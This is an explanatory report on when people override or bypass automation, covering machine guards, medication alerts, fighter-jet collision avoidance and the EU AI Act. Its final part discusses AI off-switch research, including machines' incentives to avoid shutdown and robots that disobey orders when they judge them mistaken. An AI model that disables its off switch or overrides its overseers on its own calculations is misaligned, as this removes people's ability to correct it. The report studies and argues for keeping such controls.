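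Evidence from the mid-Atlantic city that Angelova and colleagues studied is mixed. Albright suggests that the weaker judges there may have become stricter after unrelated violent crimes because they feared closer public scrutiny. But nearly half of all the judges' overrides released people whom the algorithm recommended jailing, the choice that most exposed judges to blame. Such releases should have been rare if fear of blame were the main reason for overrides.

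Protection from blame can also make people follow bad recommendations. Albright cites a study of American sentencing guidelines in which recommendations changed sentences even when officials had miscalculated them. A judge has an excuse for following a wrong recommendation but takes a personal risk by overriding it. Fear of blame may therefore prevent useful overrides as well as harmful ones. The Kentucky study does not show which kind became rarer, because it measured judges' decisions and not what released people did afterwards. Even after the law, judges departed from the lenient recommendation in about half of the cases where it applied.

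### What this says about professionals

Distrust and fear of blame probably cause overrides independently of each other. Nobody held the laboratory participants responsible for a bad forecast, so blame can hardly explain their choices. Distrust of the predictions is an unlikely explanation for the change in Kentucky, because the scoring stayed the same. Neither study shows how much each cause contributes to everyday overrides at work.

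The laboratory experiments are a poor guide to how often professionals' overrides do harm. Participants had no information that the model lacked, so those who rejected it had little chance of doing better. In the admissions task, participants' forecasts had a correlation of only 0.16 with the true results, compared with 0.53 for the model's. A call worker who can look up a family's records has much better reasons to disagree with a score.

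The experiments also showed people the right answer within seconds, so they could see both the model's errors and their own. At work, though, professionals never learn of some errors, such as needless detentions. If a system's mistakes are easier to see than the supervisor's own, she could become more averse to it than the students were. But she may also see thousands of its decisions, rather than 15, and learn which ones to trust.

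Logg and colleagues gave the same four questions to 301 ordinary people and 70 people who worked in American national security. One question was whether Britain would begin the formal process of leaving the European Union by July 2017. The ordinary participants gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than to human advice, but the professionals gave little weight to either. The professionals seem to have had too much faith in their own judgement, rather than a particular distrust of machines.

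Ignoring the algorithm's advice made the professionals' forecasts less accurate than the ordinary participants'. But this comparison covers only three events, one of which happened after the algorithm had given it a 12% chance. The professionals were also answering a one-off survey rather than supervising a system they knew.

Some professionals will therefore probably override a system more often after seeing it fail, and prefer their own judgement even when that judgement has the worse record. The size of this effect in any particular job is unknown. None of these experiments put people under a manager who wanted production to continue, or gave them an alarm that was usually false. Either condition could lead someone with no aversion to algorithms to switch off a system.

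## Whether bad design and management drive overrides

A worker can fully trust a machine's safety guard and still wedge it open because he can't see the tool with it shut. Specialists in human factors, the study of how well equipment suits its users, explain many overrides and bypasses as people switching off what gets in their way. The fault often lies with the designer, or with a manager who wanted the job finished sooner. If so, warnings and penalties will achieve little until someone removes the reason for the bypass.

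### Guards on German machines

Factory machines are a good test of whether bad design and management drive overrides, because workers bypass guards often enough for researchers to study it during normal work as well as after accidents. A typical guard is a door in front of a cutting tool. When the door closes, a metal tongue on it slides into a switch. Opening the door pulls the tongue out and stops the machine. A worker who leaves a spare tongue in the switch can run the machine with the door open.

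*Bypassing and Defeating Protective Devices of Machines* (Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth, 2006) describes two surveys by research institutes of the German accident insurers. The first collected questionnaires from 940 safety experts, mainly inspectors and safety engineers, who estimated that workers in metalworking firms had bypassed 14% of protective devices permanently and another 23% temporarily. In the second, inspectors documented 202 cases of bypassed devices and asked the operators how to improve the machines.

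The insurers' umbrella body, DGUV, later repeated the survey across all industries. DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* (2024) covers 839 people, most of them safety professionals, who responded between 2020 and 2022. On average, they estimated that workers had bypassed safeguards on 27.2% of the machines in their companies, 17.2% for particular tasks and 10% permanently. A permanent bypass is especially dangerous because it can injure someone who doesn't know about it. EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022), a summary by a French organisation that follows workplace risks, attributes about 10,000 injuries a year to bypassing, some of them fatal. It dates the start of the survey to late 2019.

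All these figures are experts' estimates, and nobody inspected a random sample of machines. The later survey recruited people at trade fairs and through social media, so those who worried about bypassing may have been more likely to answer. The injury figure of 10,000 is harder to check. It must come from a separate source or calculation, because the questionnaire asked whether bypassing had ever caused an accident or near accident, not how many people it had injured.

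The 37% figure is a share of protective devices in metalworking, while the 27% figure is a share of machines in every industry, so the fall doesn't show that the problem has shrunk. The later estimate for wood and metal firms was 39.6% of machines, but that isn't directly comparable with the 37% either, because a machine can have several devices and is counted if any one of them is bypassed. Most respondents (57%) thought bypassing had become less common over the previous decade, but 18.5% thought it had become more common.

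### What workers gain from a bypass

Workers mostly bypass guards during jobs that the guard makes difficult. When Lüken and colleagues asked in which operating modes bypassing was necessary, respondents mentioned troubleshooting 423 times, setting up the machine 372 times and automatic production 143 times. In the later survey, 63% of respondents named fault clearing as a task for which workers most often bypass safeguards, and just over half named setting up and repair.

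Operators can usually keep the guard door shut during automatic production, but to find a fault or line up a tool, they often have to watch the moving parts up close. If the manufacturer has provided no safe way to do this, they must either bypass the guard or leave the job undone. Lüken and colleagues found machines with some special modes that could not be used without a bypass. Tomei, a safety engineer, describes in *Evaluating the incentive to defeat protective devices* (2012) being called at least twice to machines that their protective devices had made unusable.

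Bypassing also varies with the type of guard. In DGUV's survey, 45% of respondents said workers frequently or permanently bypassed movable guards such as doors. Only 15% said the same of devices such as light barriers, which stop the machine when someone breaks a beam. DGUV attributes the difference to people finding these devices less of a hindrance. But light barriers may also be harder to bypass than door switches, and the survey can't separate the two explanations.

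Manufacturers sometimes show users how to bypass safeguards. About one respondent in five had seen a manufacturer's staff bypass them on site, most often while installing or testing a machine. Several reported that the fitters had explained how to do it, or that the machine had arrived with a spare tongue that could be used to defeat the safety switch.

### When managers know

Just over half of DGUV's respondents said that a superior had known about a bypass in their company, and only 17% could rule it out. DGUV took a superior's knowledge as a sign that the company tolerated bypassing, and compared the two groups.

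| | Managers tolerated bypassing | Managers did not |
|---|---|---|
| Machines with a bypassed safeguard | 33% | 22.9% |
| Machines with a permanent bypass | 10.9% | 5.7% |
| Respondents reporting an accident caused by bypassing | 36.8% | 17.9% |

DGUV takes these differences as a sign of managers' "huge influence" on safety. But managers may also know about bypasses because their factories have more of them to notice, or because an accident revealed one. Company size may explain part of the gap too, since in companies with fewer than 50 employees, managers more often knew about bypasses and workers bypassed more machines.

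Still, tolerance could encourage the practice. Lüken and colleagues found that workers who bypassed a device could work faster and in many cases suffered no consequences. Operators also rated the added danger lower than inspectors did. A worker who saves time, sees little risk and knows that the foreman will tolerate it has good reason to continue. The steam-train crew at Wootton Bassett were in a similar position, because they wanted to avoid a delay and their company rarely checked.

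### How designers score the incentive

DGUV's Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (IFA) turned these findings into a method for predicting bypasses. DGUV's *The defeating of protective devices on machines* (2015) lists an assessment matrix among the results of the 2006 study, and the institute now offers a web version. The designer lists the machine's operating modes, asks what a worker would gain in each by bypassing the guard, and scores each gain. *Stop manipulation*, a chart by the safety equipment maker Pilz, uses 0 for no benefit, + for a minor one and ++ for a substantial one.

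Here is how a designer might fill in a simplified matrix for an imaginary milling machine, which cuts metal parts behind an interlocked door:

| Operating mode | Better view | Faster work | Greater precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic production | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Setting up the tool | ++ | + | ++ |
| Watching the first part | ++ | 0 | 0 |
| Clearing metal shavings | 0 | ++ | 0 |

The designer can use the scores to find which modes of operation give people a reason to open the door. An operator who is setting up has one, because he has to bring the tool within a fraction of a millimetre of the metal and can barely see it through a scratched window. Nobody gains anything by opening the door during production, so a designer who considered only that mode would think the guard was fine.

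One solution is a separate set-up mode, which the operator selects with a key. The machine then runs with the door open, but only slowly and only while he holds down a button (a "hold-to-run" control). He can see the tool and position it precisely, so he would gain almost nothing by putting a spare tongue in the door switch. A larger window or a camera might be enough for watching the first part being machined.

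The guard slows the operator down when he clears shavings. If the machine jams 15 times in an eight-hour shift, and each time he waits 20 seconds for the tool to stop and spends 40 seconds restarting, he loses 15 minutes, or about 3% of the shift. The designer could shorten the restart or, better still, change the machine so that it jams less often. She would then score the new design in the same way to check whether it had created another reason to open the door.

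A company with hundreds of machines also has to decide which to fix first. *Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool to Prevent Bypassing Safeguards* (2020) recommends starting with the machines that have the most incentives for bypassing, and breaking ties by the number of substantial incentives. On each machine, the company should remove the substantial incentives (marked ++) before the slighter ones (+). Counting incentives is a rough method, because one overwhelming reason to bypass a safeguard could matter more than five slight ones.

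ISO 14119, the international standard for interlocks, includes the same idea in its requirements. Its 2024 edition has a chapter on designing machines "to minimize the motivation to defeat" interlocks, and an annex on that motivation. In Pilz's summary of the European version, the designer first assesses the motive for a bypass in each operating mode, then removes or reduces it through design or an alternative mode, and then takes measures against any bypass that remains foreseeable.

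One such measure is a coded switch, which responds only to a tongue or electronic tag with the right code. ISO calls a code "low-level" if there are no more than nine variations and "high-level" if there are more than 1,000. A tongue from another machine in the same workshop may well fit a low-level switch but almost certainly won't fit a high-level one. A spare left by the manufacturer would still work, so ISO counts uncontrolled spares as readily available objects, along with coins and adhesive tape.

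The remedy depends on the designer knowing the work, because the matrix covers only the tasks someone has listed, and it is usually the operators who know about the awkward ones. According to DGUV's *Prevent the defeating of safeguards*, a machine with a high incentive to bypass its safeguards counts as unsafe, and companies must not operate it. Employers are therefore responsible as well as manufacturers, and both have a reason to consult operators before buying or building a machine.

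### When most alarms are false

A guard gets in the way by blocking people's view or reach, and an alarm by interrupting them, as the flood of alarms did at Three Mile Island. When the danger is rare, nearly all the interruptions can be needless.

Suppose a hospital computer checks 10,000 prescriptions, 50 of which are dangerous. It flags 45 of the dangerous ones (90%) and 995 of the safe ones (10%), so only about 4% of its alerts are correct. A doctor who dismissed every alert without reading it would be right 96% of the time, but would let through all 45 dangerous prescriptions that the computer had flagged.

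Reducing false alerts would help far more than catching more dangerous prescriptions. If the computer flagged 1% of safe prescriptions rather than 10%, there would be about 100 false alerts, and 31% of all alerts would be true. If it still flagged 10% but caught all 50 dangerous prescriptions, the share of true alerts would rise only from 4.3% to 4.8%.

Missing some dangers can even be worthwhile to achieve this. If doctors heed one in ten of the original alerts, true or false, they stop four or five of the 50 dangerous prescriptions. If a quieter system catches only 40 of the 50 but doctors heed half of its alerts, they stop 20.

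Real override rates are about as high as this arithmetic suggests. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a 2020 review of 23 studies, found that doctors and other prescribers overrode between 46% and 96% of medication alerts. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) examined 7,098 warnings about drug combinations at a Saudi hospital in 2020 and found that physicians overrode 92% of them. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, published in 2026, also cites override rates above 90% and warns that overriding can become a habit that leads clinicians to miss true alerts.

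Expert reviewers judged many of these overrides appropriate, with the share ranging from 29% to 100% across the studies in the 2020 review. The range was 63% to 100% for drug-allergy alerts but 0% to 95% for alerts about drug combinations, so a single average would mean little. The reviewers agreed closely, but at least some of them were comparing decisions with published guidelines, which doesn't show whether the patient was harmed or would have been better off if the doctor had followed the alert.

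Even after careful filtering of alerts, some overrides are appropriate and others are not. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* studied primary-care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals, which had already removed many unimportant alerts. From 2009 to 2011, prescribers accepted 40% of the 24,849 remaining alerts. Reviewers examined 496 overrides by the 62 people who overrode most often and judged 68% of them appropriate. The others included drug combinations that risked heart damage or a sharp fall in blood pressure. The share of appropriate overrides may be different among prescribers who overrode less often.

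Physicians may also agree with many of the warnings they override. At the Saudi hospital, the most common reasons for overriding were that the physician would monitor the patient as recommended (33%) or adjust the dose as recommended (27%). If the physicians did what they wrote, they kept the prescription but acted on the warning in about 60% of the overrides. The software still recorded these as rejections because it didn't offer those actions as choices. An alert that offered a blood test or a lower dose would be overridden far less often.

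Some faulty alerts leave the recipient with nothing useful to do except dismiss them. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) describes one that told physicians to verify a patient's home medicines before the pharmacists had finished their part of the check. Another was meant for staff admitting patients to hospital, but went off when an outpatient clinician opened the record.

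Better targeting seems to reduce overrides. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) examined alerts for patients whose genes make them slow to break down certain painkillers. Clinicians overrode 37% of 2,361 alerts, compared with more than 90% elsewhere. The rate was 14% for hospital inpatients and 52% in family and internal medicine.

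Most of these overrides involved patients who had taken such painkillers before. Clinicians overrode 60% of the alerts for those patients. If the records are complete, the remaining figures imply a rate of only about 4% for other patients. Clinicians presumably reasoned that a patient who had taken the drug safely could take it again, and a genetic test doesn't show that history. This assumption isn't always safe, because the dose or the patient's health may have changed.

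Hospitals can also reserve their strongest alerts for the worst dangers. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (2026) describes a hospital where mandatory alerts stopped 97% of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings stopped 54% and reminders stopped 1%. The reminders, more than 52,000 of them, made up 42% of all alerts and stopped 517 prescriptions. Prescribers probably stopped at mandatory alerts as much because it was hard to proceed as because they agreed, so a hospital that made every alert mandatory would block a lot of good prescriptions.

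### An automatic system that waits for the pilot

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is an example of what designers can do when they treat unwanted activations as a danger in themselves. Fighter pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they have lost track of which way is up or passed out after a tight turn drained the blood from their heads. Auto GCAS takes control when a crash is imminent, rolls the wings level, pulls up hard and returns control to the pilot.

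Earlier systems only warned the pilot. According to *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015), this was not enough because the systems gave false alarms and an unconscious pilot couldn't respond to a real one. But many pilots did not want a computer to take over, and the system met "fierce resistance" from them despite its potential to save their lives, according to Air Force slides in ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021).

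The designers worked to three rules, in order of priority:

1. Do no harm to the pilot or the aircraft.
2. Do not impede the pilot's mission.
3. Avoid a collision with the ground.

Putting the pilot's convenience above avoiding a crash can prevent more crashes, because pilots can switch Auto GCAS off. Imagine one version that would prevent 98 of every 100 crashes and that pilots always leave on. A second version pulls up earlier and would prevent all 100 if left on, but it annoys pilots so much that they switch it off for a tenth of their flying. If would-be crashes are equally likely with the system on or off, the second version prevents only 90.

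To find out what pilots would count as a nuisance, the designers had them fly towards the ground in different conditions and pull up at the limit of their comfort. The pilots then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they intended. The designers measured the limit in time rather than height because 300 metres is plenty in level flight but far too little in a steep dive.

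The result was a "nuisance budget", the time between when pilots would stop regarding an automatic recovery as premature and the last moment when a maximum-effort recovery would still clear the ground. If most pilots would have pulled up by two seconds before that last moment, the budget is two seconds, and the computer should act only in those two seconds. A pilot who is awake and flying normally will therefore almost never feel the system intervene.

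Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 experimental test pilots at Edwards Air Force Base, who trusted Auto GCAS mainly because it avoided false alarms. The pilots also valued its test record and its recovery manoeuvre, which matched their training. Two arrowheads on the display moved towards each other as the aircraft approached the point of recovery, so the takeover did not surprise them.

Test pilots know far more about a system like Auto GCAS than most of the pilots who later fly with it. A separate online survey of 142 operational Air Force pilots also linked trust in the technology to its design, to what pilots had learned about it and to the situation. Both studies asked pilots about their attitudes, which is weaker evidence than a record of how often they switched the system off. Neither study compared Auto GCAS with a version that intervened earlier, so it is uncertain how much the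 nuisance budget itself contributed.

Defence Blog reported in 2020 that the pilot can also override the system while it is working. This may have made the system more acceptable, much as people in experiments were more willing to use forecasts they could slightly modify.

The Mobility Forum's *Software Saves Lives* (2022) reports 15 documented cases of people saved by automatic ground collision avoidance, and 11 F-16s saved since 2014. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, an undated Air Force Research Laboratory page, lists 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved. The figure of 15 may include three further landings that the Air Force credits to software. The F-35 received the technology in 2019, and in September 2026 the trade magazine Aviation Week reported that the Navy would begin fitting it to two more types of aircraft.

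A count of saves leaves out any needless recoveries and any crashes caused by pilots relying too much on the system. Lyons and colleagues were worried about over-reliance, which can be more tempting when a system never annoys anyone. A pilot who believes Auto GCAS will always rescue him may fly lower and harder than he used to, and could even use the arrowheads to judge how close he can get to the ground.

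### Automation and lost skill

Good design can also leave operators more out of practice. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. When designers automate most of a job and leave people the parts that machines can't do, operators no longer practise the work from day to day. But they are still supposed to take over when something goes wrong, which is when the work is hardest. Bainbridge concluded that operators of automated systems need more training than before.

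In the break-even rule, lost skill lowers *h*, the share of errors that people correct. The supervisors in the original example did more good than harm only when the system's error rate was above about 14%. If lack of practice meant they corrected a fifth of errors instead of half, but they still spoiled as many right decisions, that threshold would rise to about 29%. Better automation can therefore make human overrides less useful, both because there are fewer errors to correct and because people get worse at correcting them.

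Pilots of small aircraft face this problem now. Walsh (2026) reports in *GA Safety Group Highlights Automation Risks in CFIT Accidents* that the General Aviation Joint Safety Committee has warned that over-reliance on autopilots and declining hand-flying skills can contribute to fatal crashes into the ground. The warning is the committee's judgement about causes rather than a measurement of lost skill, but it fits what happened to the Patriot crews who had trained mainly for missiles and lost some of their ability to track aircraft.

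If operators override automation less often, they make fewer needless interventions but, by Bainbridge's argument, also get less practice for the necessary ones. They could practise in a simulator, or do the job by hand when mistakes would do little harm. Both cost money, and a manager who bought the automation to save labour may be reluctant to spend it.

### People who bypass good designs

Ralf Apfeld of DGUV wrote in KANBrief's *Machine safety* (2012) that workers bypassed safety devices on a large scale on newer machines too, and even on machines that already offered a safe way to do the job. He explained that these safe methods usually had ergonomic faults, such as a poor view or a slow pace of work.

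He may be right, but this defence could be used to explain away any evidence. Every safeguard takes somebody a little time or effort, and a critic can always find a flaw in a machine after a worker has bypassed its safeguard. A fairer test would be to score many machines on how much incentive they give workers to bypass the safeguards, and check later which safeguards workers had bypassed. If they had left those on the low-scoring machines alone, the design explanation would be much stronger.

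Existing surveys suggest that design is a large part of why people override safeguards, but not the only reason. Even where managers did not tolerate bypassing, DGUV's respondents estimated that workers had bypassed safeguards on 23% of machines. When asked what prevents bypassing, 72% chose intelligent safeguards, such as cameras that can tell a person from a machine part, and 67% chose a clear commitment from management. More chose safeguards that are harder to bypass (54%) than ones that are easier to use (42%), and almost half wanted managers to respond more severely to bypassing.

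IBF Solutions, a machine-safety company, likewise advises manufacturers that they can't rule out a bypass even when the incentive is low. A bypass should therefore take a lot of time or money and be easy to detect.

Designers would be unwise to start with these obstacles. If an operator can't set up a machine with the door shut, a high-level coded switch won't make him shut it. He may unscrew the whole guard, leaving everyone unprotected. Apfeld therefore puts removing the incentive first, obstructing the bypass second and detecting it third. People who still bypass the guard once the incentive is gone are more likely to be careless or in a hurry, so stricter measures are less likely to prevent necessary work.

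Tampering can be quite simple to detect. Apfeld suggests that the machine's controls check whether the signals they receive are plausible. If a milling machine has made 200 parts in a shift, and an operator must open the door to remove each one, the door switch should have registered 200 openings. If it has registered none, somebody has probably left a spare tongue in it.

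## The case for an off switch that is never taken away

Some engineers, lawmakers and AI researchers think someone must always be able to stop a machine, even if people often stop it when they should have left it alone. They would object if a company took this power away from staff who use it badly, which it could reasonably do if it judged overrides by their results, as the previous sections did. They have three main reasons: the machine may make a rare but catastrophic error, people have to answer for what it does, and it may be pursuing the wrong goal.

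### Why keep a switch that people misuse

The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can happen when people cannot take back control. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo, 2025) describes how the automation kept pushing the aircraft's nose down despite the pilots' persistent efforts to override it. Two crashes killed 346 people.

We can learn little about disasters like these from records of ordinary days. Suppose workers at a chemical plant needlessly stop its control system 50 times a year, and each stop costs $10,000, for a total of $500,000. Each year there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance that the system makes an error that would cause $1 billion of damage, and the workers would stop half of such errors in time. The off switch then prevents an average of $500,000 of damage a year, which equals the cost of the needless stops. But there is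 a 99% chance that no such error happens in ten years, and a manager looking back would then see only $5 million lost to needless stops.

The break-even rule allows for this, because it weighs each correction by the harm it prevents. But perhaps nobody knows whether the chance of a disaster that has never happened is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000. If it is 1 in 100,000, the switch would save only $5,000 a year. Supporters of the off switch would rather pay for needless stops than rely on the lower figure. But this makes sense only where stopping is safe. At Three Mile Island, the operators wrecked the core by cutting the flow of cooling water.

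Jalaeian and colleagues argue that people must be able to take full control of a system because they are responsible for what it does, even while the automation is in control. If a nurse will have to explain an overdose from an automatic drug pump, it would be unfair to give her a pump she can't stop. This argument holds even if nurses who stop pumps make results worse on average. But it applies only to people who bear the responsibility. If the hospital and the manufacturer agreed that the manufacturer would answer for the pump's errors, the nurse could no longer claim the switch on these grounds.

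The machine's goal may also be wrong. So far, a harmful override has meant one that leaves a worse result as judged by the system's own purpose, and that measure fails if the purpose is mistaken. A parcel company might, for example, set a scheduling program to minimise late deliveries, and the program might start refusing orders from remote villages because those parcels are often late. A manager who switches it off will make the punctuality figures worse, but she may well be right. No amount of data on late deliveries would have revealed the problem.

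The heads of AI companies have themselves argued in public about whether people should always keep the final say.

### What the rules require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which contains the override and stop-button clauses, also covers what overseers need to use them. The provider of a high-risk system must supply it in a form that lets overseers understand its abilities and limits, watch for faults and interpret its output correctly. Overseers must also be able to decide not to use the system in any particular situation. For remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Governments can waive this double check in policing, migration, border control and asylum cases where they consider it disproportionate.

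The Article does not establish an absolute right to an off switch, because overseers must have these powers only "as appropriate and proportionate". Overseers must also remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on a system, but the Article contains no matching warning about needless overrides.

Nobody has to comply with Article 14 yet. The obligations for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed them, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. Under the amending law, dated 8 July 2026 and published on EUR-Lex, Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to a list of sensitive uses that includes biometrics and the administration of justice, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws. For machinery, the Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the machinery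 rules by 2 August 2028.

Systems already on the market when the obligations begin must comply only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

Recent design guidance is firmer than the law. Jalaeian and colleagues drew up fourteen rules of thumb from a review of 120 articles and revised them after feedback from 21 practitioners. Under one rule, "Defer to People", users must always be able to override the automation. Designers should also help users break away from the automation's influence when it is wrong, because people who have stopped thinking for themselves will not use the override. Another rule is that people need enough time to step in. If other tasks overload them, they will be held responsible for actions they could not have controlled.

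Even a system that takes over from its user can satisfy these rules. Auto GCAS takes control of a fighter aircraft because the pilot may be unconscious, but a pilot who is awake can still override it. Jalaeian and colleagues say researchers still need to test the rules in practice, so for now the rules are informed advice, not proof that a guaranteed override improves results.

*A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* collects 361 requirements from standards, technical reports and research papers, and classes 11 of them as concerning override and shutdown. One requires that the operator be able to "assume partial or full manual control". Under a related requirement, a robot that has stopped after detecting a failure may resume work only when someone deliberately restarts it from outside the shared workspace.

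Some of the discussion in the study's interviews with five specialists went against the assumption that people should always control the robot. The specialists noted that a robot may have to overrule its human teammate for a while in an emergency or under time pressure. A rule that people can always take control therefore needs to specify how soon they get it back.

### The off-switch game

A stop button is of little use if the machine can disable it. In a 1951 radio talk, the computing pioneer Alan Turing imagined people keeping intelligent machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". AI researchers have since pointed out that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to avoid being switched off. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot told to fetch coffee, which it cannot do if someone turns it off first.

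Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, a paper that Russell co-wrote, used a simple game to work out when a machine would leave its switch alone. The machine's only aim is to benefit a person. It is considering an action worth *U* to her, which may be positive or negative. She knows *U*, but the machine has only a set of probabilities for it. The machine has three options:

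1. It can act at once. This is worth *E[U]*, the average of the possible values weighted by their probabilities.
2. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
3. It can propose the action and wait. The person then either allows it or switches the machine off.

A faultless person allows the action when *U* is positive and switches the machine off when *U* is negative. She therefore turns every loss into a zero and keeps every gain, so deferring to her is worth *E[max(U, 0)]*. This can never be less than the value of acting or of switching off:

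*E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)*

Suppose a program is about to book a cheap, non-refundable flight for a traveller. The dates suit her with probability 0.8, in which case the booking is worth +2 to her. Otherwise she loses the fare and the booking is worth −4.

- Booking at once is worth 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 4 = 0.8.
- Asking a faultless traveller first is worth 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6.

The program does better by asking because the traveller's answer gives it information about what she wants. If lightning cut the power at random half the time, whether or not the dates were right, the shutdown would give the program no such information, and waiting would be worth only 0.4.

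The benefit of asking also depends on how uncertain the program is. If the program were certain that the booking was worth +2, it would gain nothing by asking a traveller who never made mistakes, and any chance that she might refuse by mistake would make asking worse than booking without asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should build machines that are uncertain about their goals and that treat a person's use of the off switch as evidence about those goals.

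### When the overseer makes mistakes

Real overseers are not faultless. Suppose the traveller blocks every bad booking but also a share *f* of the good ones, perhaps because she distrusts the airline. Deferring to her is then worth

*1.6 × (1 − f)*

which falls below 0.8 once *f* passes one half. If she also lets through a share *g* of the bad bookings, deferring beats acting only while 2*f* + *g* is less than 1. A traveller who makes each kind of mistake 30% of the time is still worth asking, but one who makes each 40% of the time is not. This is the break-even rule again, except that the machine is doing the calculation.

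As before, when the system is more accurate, asking is better only if the human makes fewer mistakes. If the dates had a 0.98 probability of being right, booking at once would be worth 1.88, and asking would be worse if the traveller blocked more than about 4% of good bookings.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that some people should not have the off switch. Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. They write that it would be irresponsible for the car to show the child a big red off switch. But this is an argument about who should hold the switch, and the car could still have a permanent one held by a parent or a remote operator.

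To study adults who sometimes make mistakes, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumed that the probability of a person allowing an action is

*1 / (1 + e^(−U/β))*

Here *e* is the mathematical constant, about 2.72, and *β* measures how error-prone the person is. In the flight example, asking is worth 1.39 when *β* is 1. When *β* is 4, it is worth 0.78, slightly less than booking at once.

This formula assumes that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. The operators at Three Mile Island made more, so the model may overestimate how useful an overseer is in an emergency.

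A designer could try to keep a machine deferential by making it more uncertain than the evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this makes the machine less valuable, because it becomes worse at choosing which actions to propose. The loss is greater when it has more actions to choose from. They conclude that an overconfident machine will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective.

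Later papers relaxed the assumptions about human error. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any pattern of human mistakes and any beliefs the machine might hold, and shows that the machine's best choice depends on just five statistics. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, modelled a person who chooses partly at random when two options are almost equally good, and a machine that learns her preferences from her choices. In their model, the machine leaves its off switch working only if it is still uncertain about what she wants. Even for an uncertain machine, deferring can be a poor choice if the overseer is bad enough.

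*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that follows every order with one that treats orders as evidence of what the person wants. If the person sometimes gives bad orders, the second robot can do better, because it learns what she wants from many orders and can then disregard the occasional mistake.

That advantage depends on the robot having a good model of the person. In simulations, a robot whose model left out things the person cared about disobeyed more often than it should have, and could do worse than one that simply obeyed. Adding irrelevant factors to the model did much less harm and made the robot more obedient. Milli and colleagues therefore suggest a trial period in which the robot obeys its first ten orders and checks whether its model would have led it to do the same. If it often would not have, the model is probably missing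 something, and the robot should keep obeying. They advise that robots err on the side of obedience until their models are more reliable.

The flight example shows why this caution matters. Suppose the program estimates a 98% chance that the dates suit the traveller when the true chance is 80%, and the traveller blocks every bad booking and 20% of the good ones.

| | Booking at once | Asking first |
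|---|---|---|
| By the program's figures | 1.88 | 1.57 |
| In fact | 0.80 | 1.28 |

The best argument for an off switch that a machine can't disable is that the machine's own calculations may be wrong. If it leaves the switch alone only when it calculates that it should, the switch may fail exactly when that calculation is wrong. For example, when an error makes a travel program confident enough to book without asking, the traveller loses a chance to correct the error.

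### When the machine has information the overseer lacks

Even a faultless overseer can lose value if she knows less than the machine. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give the example of an AI assistant that has a piece of code for deleting files from someone's computer. The computer may have an old or a new operating system, and the code works on only one of them. The person knows which system she has, and the assistant knows which system the code suits. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

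| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | +3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks permission, a person with the old system should refuse, because running the code would be worth −1 on average. A person with the new system should agree, because it would be worth +2. Always asking is therefore worth 1 overall. The assistant can raise this to 7/4 by asking only about the new-system code, which might crash the computer. It can run the old-system code without asking, because the worst result is a harmless failure.

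The person in this game makes no mistakes, yet she would be better off if the assistant sometimes acted without her. But she decides without knowing which code the assistant has. If it told her, she would allow the two good combinations and block the others, which is worth 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that a machine that can pass on everything it has observed can leave every decision to a rational person without losing anything.

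Partial improvements are less dependable. Garber and colleagues also found that in some cases, giving the person more information or allowing a limited exchange of messages made the machine defer less often when both followed the best joint strategy. Limited exchanges are probably the more realistic case, because an AI system that has read thousands of documents can't pass them all on to its overseer in a few seconds.

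### A right that nobody can use

These models all assume that when a machine defers, the overseer is free to make a real decision. Ben Green doubts this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, arguing that people are generally unable to do the job that oversight rules give them. The rules then protect no one, and they can do harm, because an agency can defend a faulty algorithm by pointing to the official who has the final say.

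Poland's employment service came close to what Green describes. Between 2014 and 2019 it used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers were allowed to change the result. But according to the European Union's *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025), they had too much work, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to step in. Some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

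The same paper describes how developers can come to rely on overseers to make up for a poor system. IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended cancer treatments, some unsafe or incorrect. Its providers assumed that doctors would catch the errors, but many doctors lacked the time and the understanding of the system to challenge it confidently.

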